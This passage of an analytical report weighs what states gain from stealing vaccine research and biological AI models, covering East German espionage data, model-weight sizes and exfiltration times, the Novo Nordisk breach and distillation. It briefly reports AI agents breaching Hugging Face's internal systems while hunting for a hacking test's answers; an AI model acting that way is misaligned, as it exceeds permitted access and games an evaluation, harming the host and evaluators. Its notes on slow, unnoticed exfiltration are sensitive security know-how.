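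China did not approve its first homegrown mRNA Covid vaccine until 2023, so if Chinese hackers stole the secrets of Western vaccines in 2020, the theft seems to have brought little benefit. The delay fits the theory of absorption. Caixin's *China Clears First Homegrown mRNA Covid Vaccine* (2023) reports that CSPC, the vaccine's maker, had set up production facilities and its own supply of critical raw materials. For an mRNA vaccine, such materials include special fats that protect the fragile molecule and carry it into cells. A company that knew a competitor's exact recipe would still have needed the facilities and materials.

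However, nobody has shown that China stole the recipe for an mRNA vaccine. American prosecutors did not allege that Li and Dong got into any of the four COVID-19 companies the pair looked at. Xu Zewei's alleged theft of mailboxes and the reported Chinese break-in at the European Medicines Agency both date from the first half of 2020, months before a large trial had shown that any mRNA vaccine worked. If China stole no mRNA secrets, the lateness of its vaccine reveals little about how valuable such secrets would be.

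The date of approval also depended on policy. VOA (2023) reported that China had declined to use Western COVID-19 vaccines to support domestic research. According to *China finally approves an mRNA COVID vaccine* (Gordon, 2022), the country still allowed the BioNTech vaccine only for some foreigners in December 2022. China went without a vaccine it could have bought, so getting mRNA doses quickly was not its officials' overriding aim. It already had its own vaccines, though many scientists thought them less effective, and it relied on strict controls to limit infections until late 2022.

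CSPC's mRNA COVID-19 vaccine received emergency approval after two phases of human trials, less than a year after the regulator allowed them to begin in April 2022 (Wang, 2023, *Nation approves first mRNA COVID-19 vaccine*). The vaccine targeted BA.5, a variant that did not exist in 2020, so no file stolen that year could have contained its design.

Finally, the delay cannot be compared with how long the vaccine would have taken without the stolen research. It might have arrived on the same day or a year later, and the approval date fits both possibilities. The stolen data might also have gone into another vaccine, or into a decision to abandon one. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the thief's records of what arrived, who received it and what they did next.

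### What the East German files show

The best available measurement of what a state gained from stealing technology covers East Germany. The Stasi, its ministry for state security, ran a large network of informants in Western companies and universities, and a database of what they sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that database to estimate what the espionage was worth.

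The database lists 189,725 items of scientific and technical information that the Stasi received between 1968 and 1989, according to Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 working paper. Stasi staff recorded the date, source and keywords for each item, such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign 151,627 items to one or more of 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 concerned computers and electronics and about 33,000 concerned chemicals, but medicines did not have their own sector.

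They then compared the flow of secrets with productivity. Their measure, total factor productivity, is the output a sector gets beyond what its workers and machines account for, so it rises when a factory finds a better way of doing things. West Germany was far ahead in most sectors. The question was whether its lead shrank faster in sectors where East Germany had recently received more stolen information. In simplified form, the calculation for each sector was:

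change in ln(West's productivity ÷ East's productivity) over the next three years = β × (items received in the past three years ÷ the sector's output) + other influences

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a negative β means that espionage narrowed the gap. The other influences included each side's patenting, the size of the gap at the start, and anything constant within a sector or common to all sectors in a year. In the working paper β was −0.049. One standard deviation in the flow of secrets was about 1.4 items per million euros of output, so that much more stolen information narrowed a sector's gap by 1.4 × 0.049, or about 6.9 percentage points, over three years. The figure in the published version is 7.3 percentage points.

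This correlation would overstate the value of espionage if the Stasi had sent its spies to sectors that it expected to catch up anyway. To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson made two further estimates, one using only variation from informants already in place in 1970 and the other using only variation from informants who stopped reporting. Most informants could not easily switch industries, so neither source of variation should reflect the Stasi's later plans. Both estimates showed larger effects than the simple calculation. They also found almost no relationship between the Stasi's information and West Germany's lead over 18 other developed countries, which did not receive that information.

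The total gain is less certain than the effect per item. The published paper estimates that without the espionage, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses this as a gain of about 15%, worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. But the working paper found that without the espionage, West Germany's 189% lead in 1989 would have been 6.3 percentage points wider, which would make East Germany's relative productivity only about 2% lower. The effect per item hardly changed between the two versions, so the difference presumably comes from how the economists simulated two decades without spies. Both versions find a benefit, but its size depends heavily on assumptions about what East Germany would have done instead.

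Another of the study's findings bears directly on drug research. A small number of items produced most of the gain. The Stasi graded about 40% of what it received and gave only 2.8% of those items its top mark, "very valuable". These had by far the largest effect on productivity, while the much more numerous middling items had no detectable effect. Items with low marks also seemed to help, which suggests that the graders were not always right. The amount of data stolen is therefore a poor guide to what a thief has gained.

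The gains also depended on how capable the thief already was. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to West German productivity, the estimated effect was about eight times the average. In the quarter where it lagged furthest, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson take this to mean that only engineers near the frontier could use what they received. If so, the same file from a vaccine laboratory would be much more useful to a country with a strong biotech industry than to one without.

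Espionage also seems to have weakened East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more secrets later filed fewer patents, and the published paper concludes that espionage "tended to crowd out" ordinary research. Patents may have fallen partly because factories were working on designs they could not claim to have invented. Either way, the country was doing less of the original research it needed to take the lead. In remarks that OODA Loop reproduced, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" rather than a way to become a world leader.

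The memory chip was the most expensive example. In 1986 the head of the Carl Zeiss works in Jena formally asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit chip, much as an officer would task a hacker today, and by 1988 informants had delivered the technology. Kristie Macrakis, a historian of the Stasi, found that East Germany had earlier reverse engineered an IBM mainframe, but that the chip project needed far more than the spies could supply. She judged the whole programme a failure, whereas Glitz and Meyersson call it a success. They can both be right, because she asked whether it made East Germany a technological power and they asked whether the country would have fallen further behind without it.

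East Germany may have been unusually well placed to benefit from stolen technology. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) reports that the technology the Soviet Union stole often led to dead ends. The Stasi's informants were also mostly engineers and scientists inside the companies, who could recognise important documents, an advantage that a hacker searching for keywords lacks.

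### Victims' losses and thieves' gains

Economists can measure victims' losses from modern espionage better than thieves' gains. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, a draft paper by Kao and Tadepalli (2026), examines 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets, mostly from American companies. It links about four-fifths of them to China, and pharmaceuticals was among the industries targeted most often. In 126 cases, the information reached its intended recipient. Those victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years compared with other companies in the same industry. Companies targeted in failed attempts had no such decline, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused it.

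China's gain is much harder to find. American exports in the targeted sectors fell by about 40% over a decade, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China won a larger share of the world market there. They caution that the export results are hard to interpret because Chinese exports also rose in sectors where the theft had failed. They could identify a publicly traded company as the suspect in only 27 cases, too few to measure what the thieves earned. They also studied only cases that had become public, which may not resemble the rest.

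One possible explanation is that Chinese companies used the secrets to sell at home. The victims' sales to China also fell, as would happen if local products replaced theirs. Another possibility is that the thieves could damage a rival, for instance by undercutting its prices, without learning to make its product equally well.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, offer a more general explanation, based on weapons. They argue that technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship to rival Britain's Dreadnought. A century later China was struggling to build jet fighters equal to America's, despite having far better access to foreign information. In War on the Rocks they explain that any one of a huge number of tiny faults can make a modern aircraft fail. A fighter has several million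 lines of software, so even 5.9 defects per thousand lines, a rate they call relatively small, would leave more than 10,000 defects. Stolen plans do not show where the faults in the imitator's own version are. The imitator has to find them by testing, which takes the same experience as designing the aircraft. Their *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) gives jet engines as a second example.

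This applies fairly well to vaccines, where a small change in how the cells grow can alter the product, but poorly to drugs made by ordinary chemistry, which manufacturers in many countries routinely copy once the patents expire.

Slow imitation may have causes other than technical difficulty. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) names export controls and intellectual property law, which keep a country like China from buying the parts and tools it needs. It argues that governments would hardly bother with treaties against the spread of weapons if technical difficulty were enough to prevent it. Patents and regulatory approvals create similar legal barriers for medicines.

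Complex technology is hard to copy, but copying can become easier for some countries as their own industry improves. In testimony published as USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, James Lewis argued that better Chinese manufacturing, combined with foreign technology obtained through trade and espionage, had raised the quality of China's weapons. What a country in that position learns makes its next theft more useful. The East German results support his argument, since East Germany gained most from theft where it was already strong. An imitator can also gain a great deal without catching up. A Chinese fighter that is worse than America's may still be years ahead of the one China would have built alone, and comparing it with America's doesn't measure that gain.

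China's failure to match a foreign product in 2019, or foreign mRNA vaccines in 2021, is weak evidence about what it could achieve with later thefts. Its drug industry has since gained experience, which Gilli and Gilli say imitators lack.

### Gains that need no product

A state can benefit from stolen trial data without making a drug from it. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and companies publish their failures late or not at all. A competitor who learns that a compound damaged patients' livers can drop a similar one before spending years on it. Mandiant reported that APT41 stole trial data from a biotech company in 2015, and such data could have served this purpose whether or not the drugs worked. The competitor needs enough expertise to judge whether the failure applies to its own compound. Outsiders are unlikely to see this benefit, because the only result is a quietly cancelled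 project.

Knowing a rival's timetable and prices can be worth even more. Kao and Tadepalli describe a manager at the American sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation who passed its pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut the company. For a vaccine, the equivalent is the list of buyers, which the Russians wanted from the European Medicines Agency, according to *De Volkskrant*'s sources. A government that buys vaccines but doesn't sell them can use the same information to bargain or to decide whether to wait.

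Information about an outbreak can also change a government's decisions within days. If Vietnam got reliable figures from Wuhan in January 2020, it could have used them to decide on border checks and hospital supplies, even with no knowledge of vaccines. The email that Xu allegedly took could have helped China in a similar way. Nobody outside those governments knows whether any of this happened. Such information soon goes out of date, so an intelligence service has to keep its access or break in again to stay current.

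States' continued hacking of medical research shows that somebody thinks it worthwhile, but not that the states profit from it. An intelligence service usually judges itself by what it collects, and it does not bear the loss when factories fail to use the material. The Stasi's informants delivered more items in 1988 than in any earlier year on record, although the East German economy that was meant to use them would last less than two more years.

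## Which biological AI models are withheld, and what a thief would get

Scientists give away at least part of most biological AI models they publish, so a thief has reason to steal only a minority of them. A model is worth stealing if it does something useful that the free ones can't, and if the thief wants it more than the other things on the same network, such as the laboratory's data or its designs for new drugs.

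### What developers publish and what they keep

The widest count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. It searched academic databases for papers introducing biological models since September 2024. It used language models to sift roughly 34,000 papers and record details of 1,196 models, and staff checked the 72 most notable by hand. Developers had published the code for running about 58% of the models, the training data for 46%, the training code for 28% and the weights for 23%. Only 3.8% were available solely through an online service that other software can query.

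Some of the 77% of models without downloadable weights may not be worth stealing, because a group that publishes its code and data has released most of what another group needs to retrain the model. The share with downloadable weights may also be higher than 23%. The software that filled in the database worked from the text of each paper, and a paper can link to a code repository without mentioning that the repository also contains the weights. That would help explain why so many developers appear to have published the code for running a model but not the weights.

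*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes another analysis, which assessed 57 leading biological tools in detail and found that 82.5% had at least one open component. It also found no correlation between how openly a tool was shared and its potential for misuse, so an outsider can't assume that a private model is dangerous.

Epoch AI's survey misses many of the models a thief would most want, because it covers only models described in papers. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build for themselves. Universities produced the vast majority of the published models, but companies were far more prominent among the 72 notable ones. The United States and China together accounted for most of the models, so Chinese laboratories are already building many of their own.

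### The best free models

On 27 May 2026, Biohub, a research organisation funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, raised the standard that a private model has to beat by releasing three linked tools for free (Biohub, 2026). ESMC is a protein language model that learned by predicting the amino acids in about 2.8 billion natural sequences, much as ChatGPT learned by predicting words. ESMFold2 uses what ESMC has learned to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins, including proteins attached to one another. ESM Atlas is a searchable map of 6.8 billion protein sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures.

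Biohub's researchers also used ESMFold2 to design binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target, for five targets in cancer and immunology, and tested them in the laboratory. Between 36% and 88% of the small binders worked, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of those built like antibodies. These are Biohub's own results, from a preprint. Biohub says that the computer search took days and that developing a single binder candidate typically takes three to four years, but those years include laboratory work that the search doesn't replace.

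Free models are also the starting point for many others. About one in five models in Epoch AI's database came from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. ESM-2, an earlier member of the same family as Biohub's models, was the base for 58 of them. A state that wants a model for a particular purpose can fine-tune a free one without breaking into anything, if it has suitable data.

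### IsoDDE, the best-known private model

IsoDDE is a drug-design system from Isomorphic Labs, a London company that grew out of DeepMind and is also owned by Alphabet. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced it on 10 February with a technical report on its results. According to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, the report gave little insight into how anyone else could achieve the results, and the company has no plans to explain further.

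IsoDDE predicts how a possible drug molecule fits into a protein, how strongly the two bind, and where on a protein a drug could attach. Isomorphic Labs says the system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the cases least like its training examples, which are the hardest and often the most useful for finding new drugs. It also says IsoDDE can predict binding strength more accurately than physics-based simulations, which are slow and need an experimentally determined structure.

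One of the company's examples is cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years, drug designers believed it had one main pocket where a drug could act. Another group recently found a second, hidden pocket by experiment. IsoDDE located both from the protein's sequence alone. This is a good test of the model, but the company already knew about both pockets when it published the result.

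Isomorphic Labs reports that, on a difficult set of antibodies and their targets, IsoDDE's predictions met a strict standard of accuracy 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3's and 19.8 times as often as those of Boltz-2, an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Since IsoDDE can't have succeeded in more than 100% of cases, Boltz-2 met the standard in at most about 5% (1/19.8) and AlphaFold 3 in at most about 43% (1/2.3). The factor of 19.8 is so large partly because Boltz-2 did very badly. Approved academics can obtain AlphaFold 3's weights, and for a thief who already has them, the relevant improvement is 2.3 times.

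Outside scientists were impressed, though The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the company's benchmark results. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is building open versions of AlphaFold, told Scientific American that IsoDDE was "a major advance". He thought its accuracy on unfamiliar molecules suggested that the company had done something quite new.

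Scientists disagree about where the improvement came from. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, credits a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had tried to get drug companies' private structural data, so outsiders can't tell how much such data helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is still making gains with public data. He runs a rival project and may be optimistic about public data, but he has direct experience of working with it.

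If IsoDDE is better because of its method, a state can wait instead of stealing it, since other groups will probably find and publish that method or an equivalent. Waiting may not help if the advantage comes from private experiments.

A thief would also have to work out which parts of IsoDDE to take, because it comes in several versions and includes more than one model. Jaderberg says the company has versions other than the one in the report, including some for work with partners, that draw on different data. The company's partners are Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis. In November 2026, when it announced a $5 billion funding round, Isomorphic Labs described IsoDDE as a suite of models used with proprietary software agents. An intruder who copied one model might get a working part of the system without the other parts that make it useful.

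### Drug companies' own models and restricted services

Drug companies train models on their own experiments and have little reason to describe them in public. One of the few clues to how many a large company may have comes from the extortion group FulcrumSec, which said in June 2026 that it had taken 33 trained models and 75 datasets from the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, according to Information Age's *Ozempic-maker Novo Nordisk hit with $US25m ransom*. The company has confirmed a break-in but not the group's list of what it took. Such models may be narrow, for example predicting how one family of compounds behaves. A narrow model may have no free substitute, but it is useful mainly to someone who works on the same compounds.

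AI laboratories have begun to offer life-science models only to approved customers. The clearest example is OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model that can interpret experiments, plan new ones and operate scientific databases and tools (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States, and in September opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. Customers must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users. Amgen and Moderna are among the companies working with it.

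GPT-Rosalind is the same broad type of model as ChatGPT, so it is not a biological AI model in the narrow sense. It is also more tightly held than AlphaFold 3, because OpenAI's customers receive only answers, while AlphaFold 3's academic users receive a copy of the weights. A spy who took over an approved scientist's account could ask GPT-Rosalind questions until someone noticed, but could not copy the model through that account.

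OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences. The model's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at writing new sequences. Choosing the best of ten somewhat overstates the model's usual performance. The result still suggests that a general model can do some of the work of a specialised biological one, which gives states another alternative to stealing one.

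### How large is a stolen model?

To steal a model, an intruder has to move its weights out of the network, so the size of the file affects the risk of discovery. The calculation is simple:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often store each of a model's parameters, or weights, in two bytes. At that size, a model with 40 billion parameters takes up 80 gigabytes (GB), or 640 billion bits. A connection that carries 100 megabits a second can move it in about 1.8 hours.

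The estimate matches the size of Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, that reads and writes DNA sequences. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* and NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-40b* both give its largest version 40 billion parameters. The download page, Arc Institute's *evo2_40b*, lists the weights in two parts of 41.1 GB each, or 82.2 GB in all. Anyone can download Evo 2, but a private model with as many parameters would be about the same size.

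The number of bytes per parameter can vary. Arc Institute's *savanna_evo2_40b_base*, another version with the same number of parameters, takes up 162 GB, or about four bytes per parameter. *TurboQuant-Bio*, a compressed copy of Evo 2 made by outsiders, takes up 33.8 GB because it stores many of the weights in half a byte each. Such compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A thief who can run programs on the victim's machine could compress a model before moving it.

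| Model | Parameters | Size of the weights | Time at 100 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 93 million | Under 400 megabytes | About half a minute |
| Evo 2, compressed copy | 40 billion | 33.8 GB | 45 minutes |
| Evo 2, standard version | 40 billion | 82.2 GB | 1.8 hours |
| Evo 2, four-byte version | 40 billion | 162 GB | 3.6 hours |
| xTrimo | 100 billion | 200 GB, if stored in two bytes | 4.4 hours |

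Evo 2 and xTrimo are the largest biological models that Epoch AI names. Most of the others have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB, which a thief could transfer out in under three minutes.

State-linked hackers have allegedly stolen far more data than the standard version of Evo 2 takes up. Digital Guardian's *US Indicts Two Chinese Hackers Following Theft of Trade Secrets* totals the amounts in the indictment of Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi at just over 2,000 GB from thirteen companies in the United States and 2,414 GB from companies elsewhere. A Spanish electronics and defence firm allegedly lost 900 GB, an Australian defence contractor 320 GB and a Belgian engineering software company 142 GB, each more than the size of Evo 2. None of the three is a drug company, and accounts of espionage against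 drug companies seldom give a volume. FulcrumSec claimed to have taken 1,300 GB from Novo Nordisk, including 1,060 GB of models and datasets, which is about thirteen times the size of Evo 2.

A server that suddenly sends 80 GB to an unfamiliar address may still set off an alarm, and a developer that watches for this has a fair chance of stopping it. A patient intruder could instead send one gigabyte a day and finish in 80 days. Google traced UNC6508's activity inside a medical research institution over 26 months. Size is therefore a weak protection for biological models, though a better one for the largest language models, which are much bigger than anything in the table.

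### Why the weights could be valuable

A thief can use a model's weights without understanding how the developer made them, which avoids much of the problem of absorbing stolen knowledge. The thief still needs someone who can ask a sensible question and recognise a bad answer, but that takes much less expertise than building the model.

A state that runs a stolen model on its own computers also avoids the monitoring that comes with an online service. Free models that run locally offer the same advantage, so it is a reason to steal a private model only if that model is clearly better. IsoDDE has no public service that a state could use instead, openly or under a false name.

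The strongest reason to steal a model's weights is that they may contain what the model learned from experimental data the thief cannot get. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's abilities are closely tied to the kind of data it learned from. It cites the protein model ESM3 and Evo 2, which did noticeably worse on some tasks involving certain viruses after their developers left out data about those viruses for safety reasons. When researchers later gave Evo 2 some of the missing data, it improved on the tasks they tested. By the same logic, a model that has learned from a company's private measurements should be better than a free one in the areas those measurements cover.

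Weights are only a partial substitute for the experiments, though. The thief can use the model to make predictions about new compounds, but doesn't have the original results for compounds already tested and so can't check the model against them.

States may also be able to do more with a small improvement than other users could. Chan and colleagues expect AI tools to help states less in relative terms, because states are already capable. But they argue that even modest gains could matter more in absolute terms to a government with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. They are judging AI tools in general and do not measure this effect.

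### What would limit the gain

It is uncertain how much better private models are than free ones, and their lead may not last. Scientific American reports that models built along the lines of AlphaFold 3 nearly match it. Biohub says ESMFold2 is ahead on standard tests of predicting how proteins and antibodies attach to their targets, one of the areas where Isomorphic Labs claimed a large lead for its IsoDDE model. Outsiders can't yet tell which is better. Isomorphic's announcement came out three months before ESMFold2, and Biohub's announcement doesn't mention IsoDDE.

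Even a large lead in prediction does not produce a medicine. Among Biohub's antibody-like designs, 71% to 85% failed to bind in the first round of experiments, and binding is only the first of many things a drug must do. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* cautions that the work is still steps away from a drug that passes clinical trials. In November 2026, Isomorphic Labs still described its clinical work as a future step, although it has the model, the people who built it and billions of dollars. A thief with only the weights would be further from a drug than Isomorphic Labs.

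Chan and colleagues find the same limit in biosecurity research, where AI helps people mostly with work done on a computer and skilled laboratory work remains a substantial barrier. In a randomised study of 153 novices, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks. State laboratories aren't staffed by novices, so the study is weak evidence of how their scientists would perform. It does suggest that a thief would gain mostly in choosing what to test, and much less in the testing.

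Models also go out of date quickly. AlphaFold 3's weights stayed fully private for about six months. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), which OpenAI published within months of launching the model, describes an update that draws on a newer general model. UNC6508 collected passwords for more than a year before it reached an administrator's account. An intruder who took that long to reach a model might find that a free one was already better.

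This argument is weaker than it looks. An intruder who stays in a network can take each new version as the developer finishes it. A state that wants a drug, or an answer about one protein, needs the model only long enough to run the query, and the molecule it finds does not become worse when a better model appears.

### Weights, data, code or molecules?

A thief who can reach a company's model weights can probably also reach some of its other files, which may be more worth taking.

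| What the thief takes | What it provides | What the thief still needs | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Predictions on any question the model can handle | The code, computers, scientists to ask and test | Quickly, as free models improve |
| Training data | Results that can improve any model, now or later | AI engineers and a base model | Slowly |
| Code | The method, including unpublished tricks | Data, computers and AI engineers | Quickly, once others publish a similar method |
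| Designed molecules | Specific candidates for a drug | Chemists, laboratory tests and trials | Until the owner publishes or abandons them |

For a state with competent AI engineers, the training data are often worth more than the weights. Epoch AI judges that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power. Even the largest training runs for which it has estimates cost no more than several million dollars, which a state can easily afford. A thief with a company's private measurements could fine-tune a free model on them, and repeat this when a better one appears. The data also include failures, and a chemist can check the measurements.

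Whether data are easier to steal than weights depends on the kind of data. Evo 2's training data contain nearly 9 trillion letters of DNA. There are four letters, so simple storage takes at least two bits for each, or about 2,250 GB in total. That is 27 times the size of the weights, which would be much easier to move. Evo 2's data are public, so this is only an illustration. A drug company's private results can be far smaller. A table of a million measurements, at 100 bytes a row, takes up 0.1 GB. Such a company's data would be more valuable to a thief than its model's weights, and also smaller.

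Code is most useful when the method is the secret. If AlQuraishi is right that Isomorphic Labs has done something new, a rival could learn the method from its training code and build its own version. Digital Guardian reports that hackers allegedly took source code for the Belgian company's products, along with its algorithms for fluid dynamics, the study of how liquids and gases flow. Like a biological model, these encode a company's skill at prediction, which makes them one of the closest precedents in the indictment. However, code alone only describes how to use a model or repeat its training, so the thief would have to supply the data.

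For a commercial rival, a list of designed molecules may be the most valuable thing to steal, because someone has already given the model the right prompts, discarded most of its designs and perhaps tested the rest. In 2016 American prosecutors accused Yu Xue, a scientist at GlaxoSmithKline, of emailing and downloading confidential information for sale through companies that she and others had set up. According to Drug Discovery and Development, they alleged that she took details of more than a dozen products, and said that anti-cancer drugs of the kind she worked on typically cost more than $1 billion and take many years to develop. The alleged thief was an employee, but the files would have been just as useful to a foreign intelligence service. The Justice Department likewise said that the information Li and Dong allegedly stole, including chemical structures, would save a competitor research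 costs.

Designs have narrower uses than weights. A list of cancer drugs doesn't help a state that wants to study a new virus, whereas a good general model might. Weights are therefore more useful to a government that expects to have many questions, wants to keep them secret, and can't train an equally good model itself. A company that wants one product would do better with the designs and their test results.

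The smallest files are the easiest to take unnoticed. A protein 300 amino acids long can be written as 300 letters, so 10,000 such designs fit in about three megabytes, small enough for an email attachment. An email rule that secretly copies messages, like the one UNC6508 set up, could collect the designs if a scientist emailed them to a colleague.

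## Known attempts to steal or copy AI models

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, they were writing about general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, so they had no particular reason to look for thefts from drug companies or biology laboratories. A company that suspects a theft may also be unable to confirm it, or may prefer not to announce it.

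According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers have promised to protect model weights against criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but others have made no public commitment. Research suggests that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Hackers have already broken into leading AI companies for other purposes, and Bengio and colleagues cite an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems as an example.

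Model weights have also leaked without a break-in. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, but in March 2023, within weeks of the launch, someone posted them on a public file-sharing network.

### The Novo Nordisk breach

The closest known case to a theft of biological AI models is the break-in at Novo Nordisk, the maker of the diabetes and obesity drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. FulcrumSec, which claims responsibility, is a criminal group that wanted money and is not linked to a state.

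On 11 June 2026 Novo Nordisk (2026) announced that someone had gained unauthorised access to a limited number of its internal IT systems and copied some non-public data, including personal data. In a separate notice to clinical trial patients, it said the personal data included year of birth, biomarkers and smoking habits, but not names. The company did not mention AI models in either document.

FulcrumSec claims to have taken far more. The table compares the company's two documents with the group's claims, as Insurance Journal and Information Age reported them.

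| Subject | What Novo Nordisk confirmed | What FulcrumSec claims |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A limited number of internal IT systems | More than two months in the company's networks, starting in March |
| Amount copied | "Certain non-public data" | More than 700,000 files, about 1.3 terabytes |
| Trial patients | Data without names from some trials | Data on about 11,500 patients, without names, which the group said it would not share |
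| Drug research | Not mentioned | Source code, trial data and information on released and unreleased drugs |
| AI models | Not mentioned | 33 trained models and 75 datasets |

FulcrumSec began leaking files on 15 June, after Novo Nordisk refused to pay $25 million, according to Paganini (2026), in *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*. A later release contained 30 AI models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of cell-painting images, according to the blog of Paubox, an email security company, which relayed a report by GovInfo Security. The group had first claimed slightly more models and datasets. In cell painting, scientists stain the parts of a cell with dyes and photograph it to see how a drug changes it. About half of the 1.05 terabytes in this release therefore appears to be experimental data.

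Reuters could not immediately verify the files. Thomas Willkan of the security firm Lab-1, who has followed FulcrumSec closely, told Reuters that its claims are "usually quite legit". TechNadu's *Hackers Claim 1TB Data Theft from Wegovy and Ozempic Maker Novo Nordisk* reported that a company spokesperson said Novo Nordisk was aware of claims that the data had appeared online. That statement neither confirms nor denies that the files are real. The research site VX-Underground reported that another, unnamed hacker had also compromised the company, and FulcrumSec said that its own attack was separate. Either intruder, or both, could have been behind the access that Novo Nordisk confirmed.

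Outsiders can test this claim better than most allegations of espionage, because anyone who downloads the files can check whether they contain working models. The value of a working model is harder to judge. Information Age describes models purpose-built for Novo Nordisk's internal data, which may be too narrow to help many others. The hackers themselves wrote that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads", though they were sure that competitors would love to have the weights.

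If FulcrumSec is telling the truth, criminals have stolen the weights of a drug company's private models and released them publicly. That would be a publicly documented theft of weights, though the company has not confirmed it.

The group also claims that it received "a good deal of interest" from Chinese buyers but decided to publish the files instead of selling them. An extortionist has an obvious reason to invent rival bidders, and any real ones could have been drug companies with no connection to an intelligence service. However, once files are public, a state can download them, and investigators would not record that as espionage.

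### How the hackers say they reached the models

According to Paubox, FulcrumSec claims that it got into Novo Nordisk's systems using secrets, such as passwords or access keys, that the company had left in the JavaScript of two of its websites. Websites send JavaScript code to every visitor's browser, so anyone who knew where to look could have read the secrets. Novo Nordisk has not confirmed this. If it is true, the hackers needed neither malware nor an unknown software flaw.

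The models and datasets were reportedly on Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers store public and private AI models. The hackers said Novo Nordisk's security team noticed them about two weeks after they got into the company's source code accounts on GitHub, and about three weeks after they got into its systems on Microsoft's cloud. They claimed to have gone unnoticed on Hugging Face. The company may have been watching its code more closely than its models, though this inference depends entirely on the hackers' account.

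Hugging Face was broken into that July. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the intruder was an AI agent system, meaning software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions by itself, and it reached some internal databases and service credentials. The agents ran on OpenAI's models. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test they were taking. So this wasn't an attempt to steal models, but a developer that keeps a private model with an outside company depends on that company's security, much as vaccine makers depended on the European Medicines Agency's.

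### An intrusion at a South Korean AI company

A state-linked group has broken into at least one AI company. ESET's *APT Activity Report* describes how NegativeGlimmer, a group that ESET considers aligned with China, targeted an AI and robotics company in South Korea in January 2026. ESET believes the hackers got in through a vulnerable web server, and it detected a program there that loads Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that hackers often misuse. Many groups use Cobalt Strike, but ESET had seen the same loader a month earlier in NegativeGlimmer's intrusion at a government body in Cambodia.

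ESET thought the hackers likely wanted intellectual property, based on the victim's industry. AI and robotics are priorities in Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's industrial policy, and groups aligned with China often target the industries in that policy. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since the policy covers so much of modern industry that many victims would fit it. Help Net Security's *Oil shipments, drone makers, and a poisoned code library targeted* omitted "likely" when it summarised the finding.

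ESET did not report that the hackers copied anything, and did not mention model weights. The hackers could have been after engineering drawings, source code or customer lists, which a robotics company's network would also hold. The finding is therefore evidence of interest in a company that makes AI, much as UNC6508's search for "artificial intelligence" in medical institutions' email was evidence of interest in the subject.

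The group's other known victims in those months were mostly governments, in Cambodia and Panama. The hackers moved from ministries to an AI company within weeks, using the same tools. In 2020, groups that had spied on governments turned to COVID-19 research in much the same way.

### How distillation works

Copying a model's abilities does not require a break-in. In distillation, someone trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. The copier first collects questions covering the abilities it wants, such as writing software or solving mathematical problems. It sends them to the original model through ordinary accounts and saves the answers. It then trains its own model on the pairs of questions and answers, adjusting the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

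loss = average of −ln P(original's answer, given the question)

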